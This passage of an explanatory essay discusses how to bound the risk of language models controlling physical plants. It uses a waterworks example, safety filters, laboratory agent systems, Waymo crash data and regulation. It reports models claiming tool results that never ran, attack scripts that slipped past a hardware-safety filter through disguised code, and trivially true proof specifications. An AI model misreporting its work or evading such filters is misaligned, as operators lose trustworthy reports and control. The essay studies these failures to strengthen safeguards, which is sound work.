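This guarantee requires no assumption about how the model works, but it does require the new situation to be like a random draw from the same source as the old ones. A storm or a new chemical supplier breaks that condition. The guarantee is also an average over all situations, so the range could contain the right dose almost every time in ordinary weather and usually miss it in storms. Guaranteeing that a finite range misses no more than one dose in a million also takes at least 999,999 past situations with known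 right answers.

### Estimating and bounding rare outputs

Other methods use information from inside the language model instead of waiting for a bad output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where ordinary sampling takes too long. One technique breaks a rare event into stages and multiplies their probabilities. If one output in ten reaches the first of six warning levels, and one in ten of the outputs at each level reaches the next, then one in a million reaches the sixth, although no stage is rarer than one in ten.

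At the waterworks, the warning levels could measure how far a dose differs from the usual dose for the current flow. The technique works well if outputs approach the hazard gradually. But a dropped minus sign can turn a normal command into a hazardous one in a single step, so the earlier stages may not reveal it.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to estimate how often a model produces harmful outputs. Jones and others sample prompts from a dataset to forecast rare behavior. Angell and others sample from an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful outputs more often, and use the results to estimate the original model's rate. Both methods depend on the sampled prompts resembling those in use, and the second also needs the unsafe version to make every kind of error that the original could make.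 According to Nazeri and colleagues, neither method guarantees an accurate estimate.

Their own method does prove a lower bound on the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The model's possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the model gives each branch a probability. The method searches for branches that lead to harmful answers and adds up their probabilities. If the program that labels answers as harmful is correct, the search may miss some harmful branches but never counts a harmless one. The true probability of harm is therefore at least as large as the sum, however poorly the search works.

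In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, for the ingredients of an explosive, and labeled an answer harmful if it named any of three acids. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answer and showed only that the probability of one was between zero and about 5 percent. The tree search proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million, and therefore above zero, for this model, prompt and setting.

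A plant needs an upper bound, which shows that the probability is low enough, because a lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous but never that it is safe. Nazeri and colleagues describe obtaining an upper bound by ordinary sampling with a confidence level, which again requires about 3/p clean samples or slightly more.

Device commands could be easier to analyze than essays. If a model may answer only with one of 1,000 doses, and writes no reasoning first, engineers with access to its probabilities can calculate the exact chance of each dose for a given prompt. But the waterworks produces a new prompt every minute, so engineers can learn little about a year of operation from the result for one prompt. It is also hard to label each dose as right or wrong. A simple program can detect a dose above a fixed maximum, but to detect a wrong dose within the normal range, it needs the chlorine's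 actual strength.

### Requiring less of the model

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the plant so that nobody has to demonstrate an extremely low failure rate for complex software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the required reliability.

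Dividing the task in this way greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose the waterworks adds a separate mechanism that misses one hazardous dose in 100, lowering the rate from 1.2 per 10,000 hours to 1.2 per million hours. Showing the lower rate from the whole plant's record would take about 285 years without a failure. Testing the two parts separately takes almost three years without a failure for the model and its existing checks, and 300 trials without a miss for the mechanism. The plant can multiply the two results only if the mechanism is no more likely to miss the doses that get past the other checks than other hazardous doses.

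## What can an independent safety mechanism guarantee, and what can it not?

An independent safety mechanism applies fixed rules, so it doesn't depend on anyone judging whether the model is right. Samani and Atkeson distinguish three kinds by when they act. A validator checks a plan or code before the system uses it. A filter changes a command as the system executes it. A runtime monitor watches the process and hands control to a fallback when a violation is near.

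An independent mechanism must also work when the rest of the system doesn't. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, recommends interlocks and emergency stops that keep working even if the model, the network or the coordinating software fails.

### Interlocks and safety instrumented systems

The simplest interlocks contain no software. For example, the waterworks can put a flow switch in the power circuit of its chlorine pump, so that the pump has power only while water is flowing. If the water stops, the pump stops too, whatever dose the model has set. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, compares such limits to a circuit breaker, which trips in response to the current regardless of any software. Young proposes similar hardware limits on a robot's speed, force and reach.

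A safety instrumented system handles hazards that must be detected by measurement. It has its own sensors, a small dedicated computer and a final device such as a shutoff valve, all separate from the equipment that normally runs the process. When a reading crosses a limit, the system trips, meaning it moves the process to a safe state. Engineers often choose a valve that needs power to stay open, so a cut cable also causes a trip.

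A sensor can miss a dangerous level or report one that doesn't exist. Suppose that each chlorine probe makes either mistake 1 percent of the time, independently of the others:

| Arrangement | Misses a dangerous level | Trips falsely |
|---|---|---|
| One probe | 1% | 1% |
| Two probes, either can trip | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two probes, both must agree | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three probes, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

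Process plants often use the last arrangement because it reduces both kinds of mistake. The figures are too optimistic if the probes share a cause of failure, such as a faulty reference solution.

### A dose limit and a rate limit

Suppose the waterworks' pump normally delivers 100 milliliters of chlorine solution a minute. On the busiest day of the year the water flow is 2.5 times as high, so the engineers set the maximum dose at 250. They also let the dose change by at most 5 from one minute to the next. If the last dose was u₀ and the model now orders v, the pump delivers

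u = min(250, u₀ + 5, max(0, u₀ − 5, v)).

If the model outputs 9,000, the pump goes from 100 to 105. If it keeps outputting 9,000, the dose rises by 5 a minute until it reaches 250 and stays there. This limit is provable because, if the last dose was between 0 and 250, the formula keeps the next one in that range for every possible v.

The two limits do much less against the doubled dose in the running example, because 200 is below the maximum and the rate limit only spreads the increase over 20 minutes. If an alarm sounds at 130, the staff have 14 minutes to find the mistake before the dose reaches 200. The rate limit works better against an error that affects a single command, such as a dropped minus sign, because the dose is then off by at most 5 percent of its normal value for one minute.

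### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, lets a plant use a controller that nobody fully understands. It has three parts:

1. A complex controller, here the language model, normally runs the process.
2. A simple controller, which engineers have analyzed thoroughly, stands ready to take over.
3. A switch checks at each step whether the simple controller could still keep the process safe if it took over at the next step. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

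The safety argument depends only on the simple controller, the switch and the calculation of when to switch. At the waterworks, the simple controller could set the dose in proportion to the flow. If the chlorine in the storage tank must never exceed 1.5 times its normal level, and solution already in the pipe can raise it by another 0.1 after the switch acts, the switch has to act at 1.4.

### Checking what could happen next

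A reachability check calculates every state the system could reach after a command, allowing for measurement errors and disturbances. It permits the command only if all those states are safe. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* gives a simple example, a warehouse robot that wants to drive at 1.2 meters per second. The robot takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 meters per second squared, and keeps a margin of 0.2 meters. The clear distance it needs is

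d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m = 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 meters.

If a pallet hides part of the aisle and the robot can rely on only 0.8 meters of clear floor, the check must block the command or lower the speed. At 1 meter per second, the robot needs about 0.76 meters. The less certain the robot's position or surroundings are, the more commands the check must block.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function does not need to calculate every future state. Engineers choose a function h of the system's state x that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The filter permits a command u only if

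ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. As the system approaches the limit, h must fall more slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all. A system that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one, as long as some command always meets the condition and the equipment can carry it out.

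Suppose that 5 percent of the water in the waterworks' tank is replaced each minute. Let x be the chlorine level in the tank and u the level in the water flowing in, both as multiples of the normal level. Then x changes at a rate of 0.05(u − x). With a limit of 1.5, the engineers can set h = 1.5 − x and α(h) = 0.1h. The condition becomes

−0.05(u − x) + 0.1(1.5 − x) ≥ 0, or u ≤ 3 − x.

While the chlorine in the tank is at its normal level of 1, the filter allows a doubled dose. When the level reaches 1.2, the filter reduces the dose to 1.8, and at 1.5 it allows a dose of no more than 1.5. The chlorine level approaches the limit but never passes it. Customers still get water with up to 50 percent more chlorine than normal, because the filter corrects the command only as far as the limit requires.

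Du and Chan recommend putting certified filters of this kind between a language model and the actuators. In their view, a system with irreversible physical effects needs a bound on the model's error, which better average behavior cannot replace.

### Two laboratory systems

*APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of such checks with current language models. It describes an AI agent at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory, that mainly analyzes data but can also move motors. Before each motor command, ordinary code checks the limit switches, the target position, the size of the move, the speed and the duration of any continuous movement.

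The researchers gave 50 dangerous scenarios to each of four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. With the five checks in place, none of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command. When the safety rules appeared only in a prompt of about 700 tokens, 15 trials produced one. Nine of these commands were overly large single moves and four were positions out of range, which a line or two of code can detect.

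The trials used a simulated motor controller. By the rule of three, 200 trials without a failure only support, on their own, a failure rate below 1.5 percent. The code is better evidence because it blocks any command that breaks one of its rules, and the trials mainly confirm that the researchers connected it correctly. Every scenario called for a refusal, so the trials didn't measure how often the checks would block a legitimate move.

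APEXA also has a fixed check against one kind of hallucination. Tripathi and colleagues saw models report detailed comparisons of calibrations that had never run, including file sizes and a verdict that two files were identical. One cause was a gateway that could silently drop a model's request to run a tool. The software now rejects any reply that contains such a request when no tool ran, and prompts the model to try again. After repeated failures, it reports that no tool ran. A tool can still run and give a useless result, for example when a fitting program reports success but returns roughly its starting value.

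In the second system, the model writes its own control programs. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.8 ran an experiment at Duke University that traps charged atoms and molecules and controls them with lasers. A filter first simulates each program and checks every hardware operation against the limits operators have set for each device. If all operations are within the limits, the filter issues a single-use authorization for that exact program. If the simulation is inconclusive, the filter blocks the program and a person decides.

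The team attacked the filter with 1,932 test scripts and about 250 other tests, using a second installation at the University of Maryland. The filter rejected every direct attempt to exceed a configured limit, including attempts to build up a forbidden value over many repetitions. It also approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a control set, which supports a false-rejection rate below about 0.5 percent for scripts like these. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of false rejections to the filter's fixed rules. But a fixed rule can also block the same legitimate script every time, so the result depends at least partly on well-chosen limits.

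Some scripts got past the filter, whose first check missed a few kinds of disguised code. All the evasive scripts it approved used indirect constructions that were absent from the legitimate ones, so this weakness matters more for attacks than for honest mistakes. The simulation also does not reproduce every feature of the devices, which could affect both. The team gave the model no connection to an oven that loads atoms into the trap, which is a stronger protection than the filter.

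### What the guarantee covers

Without a good safety mechanism, engineers need evidence about the model's future commands, which may take years to collect and may lose its value when the developer updates the model. With the dose limit, they can prove that the pump never delivers more than 250, whatever the model commands, and the proof still holds if the model changes. A safety rule in a prompt gives no such proof because, as *Assured autonomy* puts it, "prompts are not enforceable constraints".

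The guarantee has conditions, however. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* states that a robot will not collide and its forces will stay within their limit if its surroundings stay within the range the designers planned for and its speed stays below a maximum. If either condition fails, the proof no longer applies.

The guarantee also covers only the property that engineers wrote down. Let c be the share of hazardous commands that break one of the rules, and f the chance that the mechanism fails when it should act. The share of hazardous commands that get through is

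(1 − c) + c · f.

If 60 percent of the waterworks' 53 hazardous commands a year break a rule and the mechanism fails once in 1,000 times, about 21 hazardous commands get through each year. Making the mechanism ten times as reliable would still let about 21 through, but adding rules that raise c from 60 to 90 percent would cut the number to about 5. For the mechanism to miss only one hazardous command in 100, its rules would have to cover more than 99 percent of them.

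Reviewers are most likely to notice the extreme doses that a fixed limit already blocks. The limit may therefore allow a larger share of the hazardous commands they miss than of hazardous commands overall, so the plant can't multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often a hazardous command gets past both.

A filter can also hide a change in the model. If an update makes the model order twice as many excessive doses, the pump's record may not change. Samani and Atkeson recommend recording each command before any filter acts on it, so that operators can measure the model's own reliability.

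### Permitted commands and missing rules

The waterworks could stop the doubled dose with a stricter rule, such as a maximum of 1.5 times the normal dose for the current flow. But when the chlorine solution really is at half strength, the right dose is double the normal one, and the rule would block it. The rule therefore needs a measurement of the solution's strength that doesn't depend on the log.

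Engineers can also fail to think of a rule. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that blocks a robot's forward move if laser measurements show that the move would end with too little clearance. The filter treats turns as inherently safe because the robot stays in place. That is reasonable for a small round robot, but a robot carrying a long pipe could hit someone by turning. In the trapped-ion experiment, the combined power of several laser channels can be too high even when each channel stays within its limits, unless an operator has added a limit on the total.

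Young argues that no set of rules can fully capture a concept such as harm. In the notation of information theory, if O is the truth about what is harmful and I is the specification, the information they share is less than the total information in the concept:

I(O; I) < H(O).

The general law behind this result shows only that the shared information can't exceed the total. To show that it is strictly less, Young has to assume that some of the concept's ambiguity never enters the specification. That is plausible for "harm" in an open world. But a waterworks needs a much narrower specification, such as a range for the chlorine level. Engineers can state that range completely, even if it doesn't cover every way of harming a customer.

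Samani and Atkeson suggest tracing each statement in a specification to the requirement it comes from, then looking for requirements that the specification omits or contradicts. This finds rules that someone forgot to write into the software, but not hazards that nobody has identified.

### False readings and silent failures

A filter that enforces the correct rule can still permit an unsafe action if its measurements are wrong. Suppose dirt on the tank's probe makes it show half the true chlorine level. When the true level is 1, the barrier function uses a reading of 0.5 and permits any dose up to 2.5, so the doubled dose passes unchanged. The level in the tank rises toward 2, well above the limit of 1.5, while the probe's reading approaches 1, which is normal. If the model uses the same probe, the low reading may also have caused it to raise the dose.

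*Silent Failures in Physical AI* calls this a silent failure because the equipment keeps running and nothing reports an error. Under its formal definition, a system fails silently when it authorizes an action that is unsafe in the true state of the world, or when it authorizes an action without enough evidence about that state. A robot that drives through a hidden part of an aisle has therefore failed even if it hits nothing. In the warehouse example, an outdated map may show the blocked aisle as free. A filter for harmful instructions accepts "move to the target pallet", and the motor controller accepts the speed. Unless another check tests whether the map is reliable, the robot drives into the obstacle.

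The review recommends authorizing an action only if it is safe in every state consistent with the evidence. This works if those states include the true one. A probe that is accurate to within 5 percent when clean may be off by 50 percent when dirty, and a filter that assumes 5 percent will not account for the larger error. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends routine testing with sensor disagreement, calibration drift, wear, and people entering the workspace.

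The filter's model of the plant can also be wrong. The barrier function for the tank assumes that new water mixes evenly with the old. If some of the new water flows straight to the outlet, a few customers may get water at twice the normal concentration while the tank's average is still close to normal.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A fixed-rule program acting on false sensor readings contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, with no AI model involved. The program, called MCAS, pushed the nose down when the wing appeared to meet the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

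On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using read about 21 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not climbing too steeply. The pilots countered this more than 20 times, but MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea. A false reading also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

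As Daniels and Tudor noted, the software met its requirements, so proving that it did would not have prevented the crashes. A fixed rule makes behavior predictable, but under this one the software flew the aircraft toward the ground whenever one sensor gave a certain false reading.

Boeing's revised version of MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome its effect by pulling on the control column. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but MCAS can stay off when they disagree because pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

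A chlorine interlock needs similar limits. If a false high reading can shut off the chlorine pump, customers can receive untreated water even when the model has made no mistake.

### Late intervention and the lack of a safe state

A mechanism that detects every violation can still act too late. In some simulations, Volvo's emergency brake did not prevent the Tempe collision. The Simplex switch at the waterworks has to act at 1.4 because solution already in the pipe keeps raising the level afterwards. If that solution can add 0.3 instead of 0.1, the level can reach 1.7.

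Some systems cannot safely stop. An aircraft in flight needs a fallback that can keep flying it, which is much harder to build than a switch that turns off a motor. A waterworks can't just stop the chlorine, but it may be able to close the outlet and safely supply customers from a reservoir for as long as the stored water lasts.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping a physical action midway can create risks of its own. A robot arm may be safe when idle, but if it freezes while lowering a heavy part, it leaves the part hanging over the workers below. Factories may already have set positions that their valves and machines move to after a failure, but these may not cover every action an AI model can start. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing the robot's authorization at random points during tests and comparing its behavior with the approved plan. The records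 should also show how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuator.

### False trips and lost function

Every rule that blocks dangerous commands can also block useful ones. Suppose the flow through the waterworks rises by half within a minute. The right dose is now 150, but the rate limit allows an increase of only 5 a minute. At first, the water entering the tank gets only about two-thirds of the chlorine it needs, and the dose takes ten minutes to catch up. The engineers could allow faster dose changes when the flow meter shows a change, but a false reading could then cause a rapid overdose.

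People may weaken a safety mechanism because of false alarms, as Uber did when it delayed its test cars' emergency braking. If a plant's chlorine pump trips every week for no reason, the staff have a strong motive to bypass the interlock.

Strict rules can also prevent a model from doing some kinds of work. In the trapped-ion system, the simulation assumes that the light detector always counts zero photons, so it follows only one branch of a program that reacts to measurements. Checking every branch soon becomes impractical because the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of measurements. The filter therefore can't verify programs whose later steps depend on measurements made during the experiment. Wang and colleagues say this did not affect their calibrations, whose operations were all fixed in advance, but the restriction rules out the fast corrections that some quantum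 experiments need.

Many requirements have no fixed rule that a mechanism could enforce. If a user asks a robot for "the bowl" and there are two on the table, the physics of the scene doesn't show which one the user means. Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a planner that uses conformal prediction to keep a set of likely actions. The robot acts if only one remains and otherwise asks the user. This bounds the risk of choosing the wrong action, assuming new requests resemble earlier ones, but the method is still probabilistic.

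### Hardware failures and cheaper proofs

The equipment that enforces a rule can break. A relay can stick, or a valve that has been open for years can fail to close. If such a failure stays hidden until the next test, the average chance that the device won't work when the plant needs it is approximately

λT/2,

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. A valve that develops one such failure every 50 years, with one test a year, is out of order 1 percent of the time on average. With monthly tests, the figure is about 0.08 percent. A fixed rule therefore still leaves a failure rate, which safety integrity levels limit, but engineers can measure it on thousands of similar valves.

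Software does not wear out, but it can contain errors from the start. Formal verification can rule out some of these errors by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for all permitted inputs. Until recently this took years of expert work, such as the 20 person-years spent verifying the seL4 operating system kernel. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

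These libraries are not safety systems for industrial plants, and the proofs cover a narrow property. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that programs starting at 239 test entry points exit normally in a modeled computing environment when inputs are under 64 megabytes. But a dose filter is far smaller than most software libraries, so the results are good evidence that plants will be able to afford verified filters. A language model can write the proof, because a separate program checks every step and rejects any that are wrong.

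The verifier can't check whether the proof is about the right property. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three tests for programs and proofs written by language models, from weakest to strongest: whether the verifier accepts the proof, whether the proof refers to the specification at all, and whether the specification expresses what people need. A model could define a "safe dose" by a condition that is always true, and the verifier would accept a proof that every dose is safe.

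A less obvious mistake could also pass the first two tests. Suppose the specification limits the dose to 250 milliliters a minute, but the pump applies the number as 250 milliliters a second. The proof would still be valid, but the pump could deliver 60 times the maximum. An engineer can find this error by running the pump into a measuring cylinder for a few seconds before connecting it to the water supply.

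## How much residual risk is acceptable, and who decides?

Every protection leaves some risk, so a plant's owners have to decide when they have done enough. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for people who draft safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Engineers can estimate a risk, but they can't calculate how much of it people ought to accept.

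### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a mine, the court interpreted this to mean that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may stop only when these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers call such a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

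The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, put numbers on the principle in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001):

- If a member of the public has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying from an activity, the risk is normally unacceptable, whatever the benefits. For workers, the limit is 1 in 1,000.
- If the chance is below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable, and the regulator usually asks for nothing more.
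- Between these limits, the risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

Suppose the waterworks supplies 50,000 people, 1.05 hazardous doses a year reach the pump, and one in ten of them kills one person. Each customer then has about a 2 in a million chance per year of dying from such a dose, which is between the two limits. A fixed dose limit that prevents 60 percent of the deaths would save about 1.3 lives over 20 years. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is about £2.5 million. The operator would clearly have to install the dose limit if it costs £50,000, but would not have to build a second waterworks for £100 million.

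The risk to each person can be low even when the risk of an accident that kills many people is too high. Suppose instead that only one hazardous dose in 1,000 is deadly, but that it kills 50 people. Each customer's risk falls to about 1 in a million, which is close to broadly acceptable. But the plant would have such an accident about once every 950 years, and HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if one is expected more than once every 5,000 years.

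### The case against demanding elimination

A plant that waits for a perfect model keeps its current operators and controllers, and they also fail. People misread gauges, and a conventional program can act on a false reading, as MCAS did. If the waterworks' operators cause two hazardous doses a year and the model with its checks would cause one, each year of waiting leads to one extra hazardous dose.

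Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, made a similar argument about roads in July 2026. In a statement reprinted in CDOT's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, cites a RAND modeling study, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

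That conclusion depends on early deployment not delaying later improvements. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, note that two notorious crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down entire driverless programs. One was Uber's crash in Tempe. In the other, a car from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A serious accident can therefore also prevent a program from saving lives later.

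### Waymo's record

Driverless cars offer the best test of the argument because they have driven a long way on the same streets as human drivers. Waymo announced on September 24, 2026, that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo, approximately | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
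| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals treat crashes as independent and the human rate as exact, so they account for random variation but not for errors in the comparison.

The comparison group is all passenger vehicles on the same kinds of street in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward, because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

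Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, most recently in 2025 with data from 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated-car crash types, the largest reduction in the 2025 paper was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, provide an independent check. During the study period, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while people often don't report crashes at all. The researchers therefore read the reports on 977 incidents involving several companies' automated cars and judged which of them a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. The researchers compared these with about 900,000 police-reported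 crash involvements in 222 billion miles of human driving from 2021 to 2024.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

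A ratio below 1 favors Waymo. The intervals for pedestrians and cyclists include 1, so these data couldn't show whether Waymo was better or worse. The company's newer figures cover more than five times the distance. They include 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65 expected.

The results also vary by city. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, though that figure is based on only two crashes.

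### Is the comparison fair?

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so fewer people could be hurt. But empty cars can't explain most of the difference. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes.

The average human crash rate is a low standard for automated cars because it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a car "safe". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard of being at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It is hard to measure how often such drivers crash, because mileage records don't show who was sober and attentive. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that compared its cars with newer human-driven cars,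 a stricter comparison. Waymo's injury claims were still 90 percent lower, but newer cars don't necessarily have better drivers.

The results for Waymo's cars come only from urban roads mapped in advance, in five areas that don't get much snow (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also combines crashes from all its software versions, so the newest version could be better or worse than the average. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's president, David Harkey, drew a suitably narrow conclusion, calling the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

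The main lesson for a waterworks is that a fallible learned system can do less harm than people. Waymo's record comes from a complete system of sensors, software and safety reviews before each release, with remote staff who can give the car more information in unusual situations, so it does not show that training alone can make a system less harmful than people. It also isn't evidence about language models that control pumps.

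### Deaths and rare catastrophes

The Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied included no deaths. But at the human rate in their data, we would expect only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance Waymo drove. A system exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have had a 33 percent chance of being in no fatal crashes.

Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about fatal crashes, and it does not list them separately. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's three serious crashes would be weak evidence of an improvement if all were fatal, and fairly strong evidence if none were. The count of serious crashes could rise, because Waymo waits for police reports before it includes some of them.

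Crash rates are even less informative about failures that affect many cars at once. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a faulty update makes a whole fleet misread a common traffic signal, killing 500 people. That averages half a death a year. But the fleet would have a 99.5 percent chance of going five years without the accident, and its record would look excellent. HSE's separate limit for accidents with many deaths covers this kind of risk, but regulators would have to estimate the risk from the system's design rather than its crash record.

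### Cummings's case for exclusion

*Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) proposes that governments and other organizations ban generative AI (models that produce text, images or sound, including language models) from controlling or guiding any weapon. The ban would last until researchers can predict hallucinations and developers have realistic places to test their systems. The paper extends the argument to every safety-critical system, meaning any whose failure could injure or kill someone.

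Her argument starts from the kind of judgment needed to use a weapon. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed an Iraqi plant with a sign in English that said it made baby milk. American officials said that the sign was a trick and that the plant made biological weapons, and people still dispute whether it was a legitimate target. Deciding such a case means weighing possible deception and missing facts under time pressure. A model that may invent facts makes an already uncertain decision more uncertain.

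Cummings does not expect anyone to eliminate hallucinations, but thinks researchers could learn which conditions make them likely. Engineers need that knowledge to decide what to guard against. If shadows in tunnels caused a car to detect objects that weren't there, for example, they could give it brighter headlights. She does not think human supervision solves the problem for weapons, because operators who receive many false reports under time pressure become overloaded and start accepting whatever the system recommends.

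Some of her evidence is out of date. She cites a study in which GPT-4 made successful plans in only about 12 percent of attempts, and hallucination rates of 33 to 79 percent that OpenAI reported for its models. The best models of late 2026 are far more reliable. But a lower average rate does not resolve her main objection, which is that nobody can predict when a model will hallucinate.

Self-driving cars are a harder case for Cummings's broader claim. She reports that they have had about twice as many crashes from braking for objects that did not exist as from missing real ones, and she calls these false detections hallucinations. Waymo's figures include any crashes of this kind, and its cars still crash less often than human drivers. She would reply that these cars did not contain generative AI when she wrote, and that people supervise them remotely.

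Banning generative AI until its hallucinations are predictable also makes more sense for weapons than for pumps. A fixed dose limit works even if no one can predict when the model will order too much chlorine, but no comparable rule can reliably distinguish a weapons plant from a milk factory. Cummings also found no public data on how generative AI performs in weapons, so there is no record comparable to Waymo's mileage.

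Cummings discusses the serious objection that a ban could delay the knowledge needed to lift it. Developers learn how systems fail by using them in the real world, and nobody knew how common phantom braking was until cars were on the road. She proposes in response a national research program on hallucinations, as well as physical test ranges where systems can be tested in rare situations without endangering the public.

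### The guidance for industrial plants

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. The guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can hallucinate, which would give operators false information.

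The guidance does not rule out all use of AI in a plant. It describes simple predictive models that run on local controllers, and language models that typically work in business networks on data exported from the plant. It recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access to that network. The waterworks' model has much more authority than this, because it sets the dose every minute.

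Whether setting the dose is a safety decision depends partly on the plant's design. If a separate mechanism enforces every limit that protects customers, the model controls only how the plant runs within those limits. But if a wrong dose within the limits can still hurt someone, setting the dose is a safety decision, even if the model has no official safety role.

The agencies also want plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They expect human oversight to catch errors and keep operators' skills in use. But they warn that people who rely too heavily on AI can miss critical information that the AI fails to detect, and can lose the skills to run equipment manually. When AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice.

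These recommendations are compatible if the plant does not treat a person's approval as its main protection. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI against other sensors, or even their own senses. They also recommend setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They accept that risk cannot be eliminated and tell plants to prepare for AI failures.

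The guidance is voluntary and sets no acceptable failure rate. It doesn't specify what evidence would justify letting a language model make a safety decision, so a developer with an excellent test record would not know whether that record was good enough.

### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's preamble describes these components as protecting the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. The waterworks' model might not qualify, because it sets the dose as part of normal operation.

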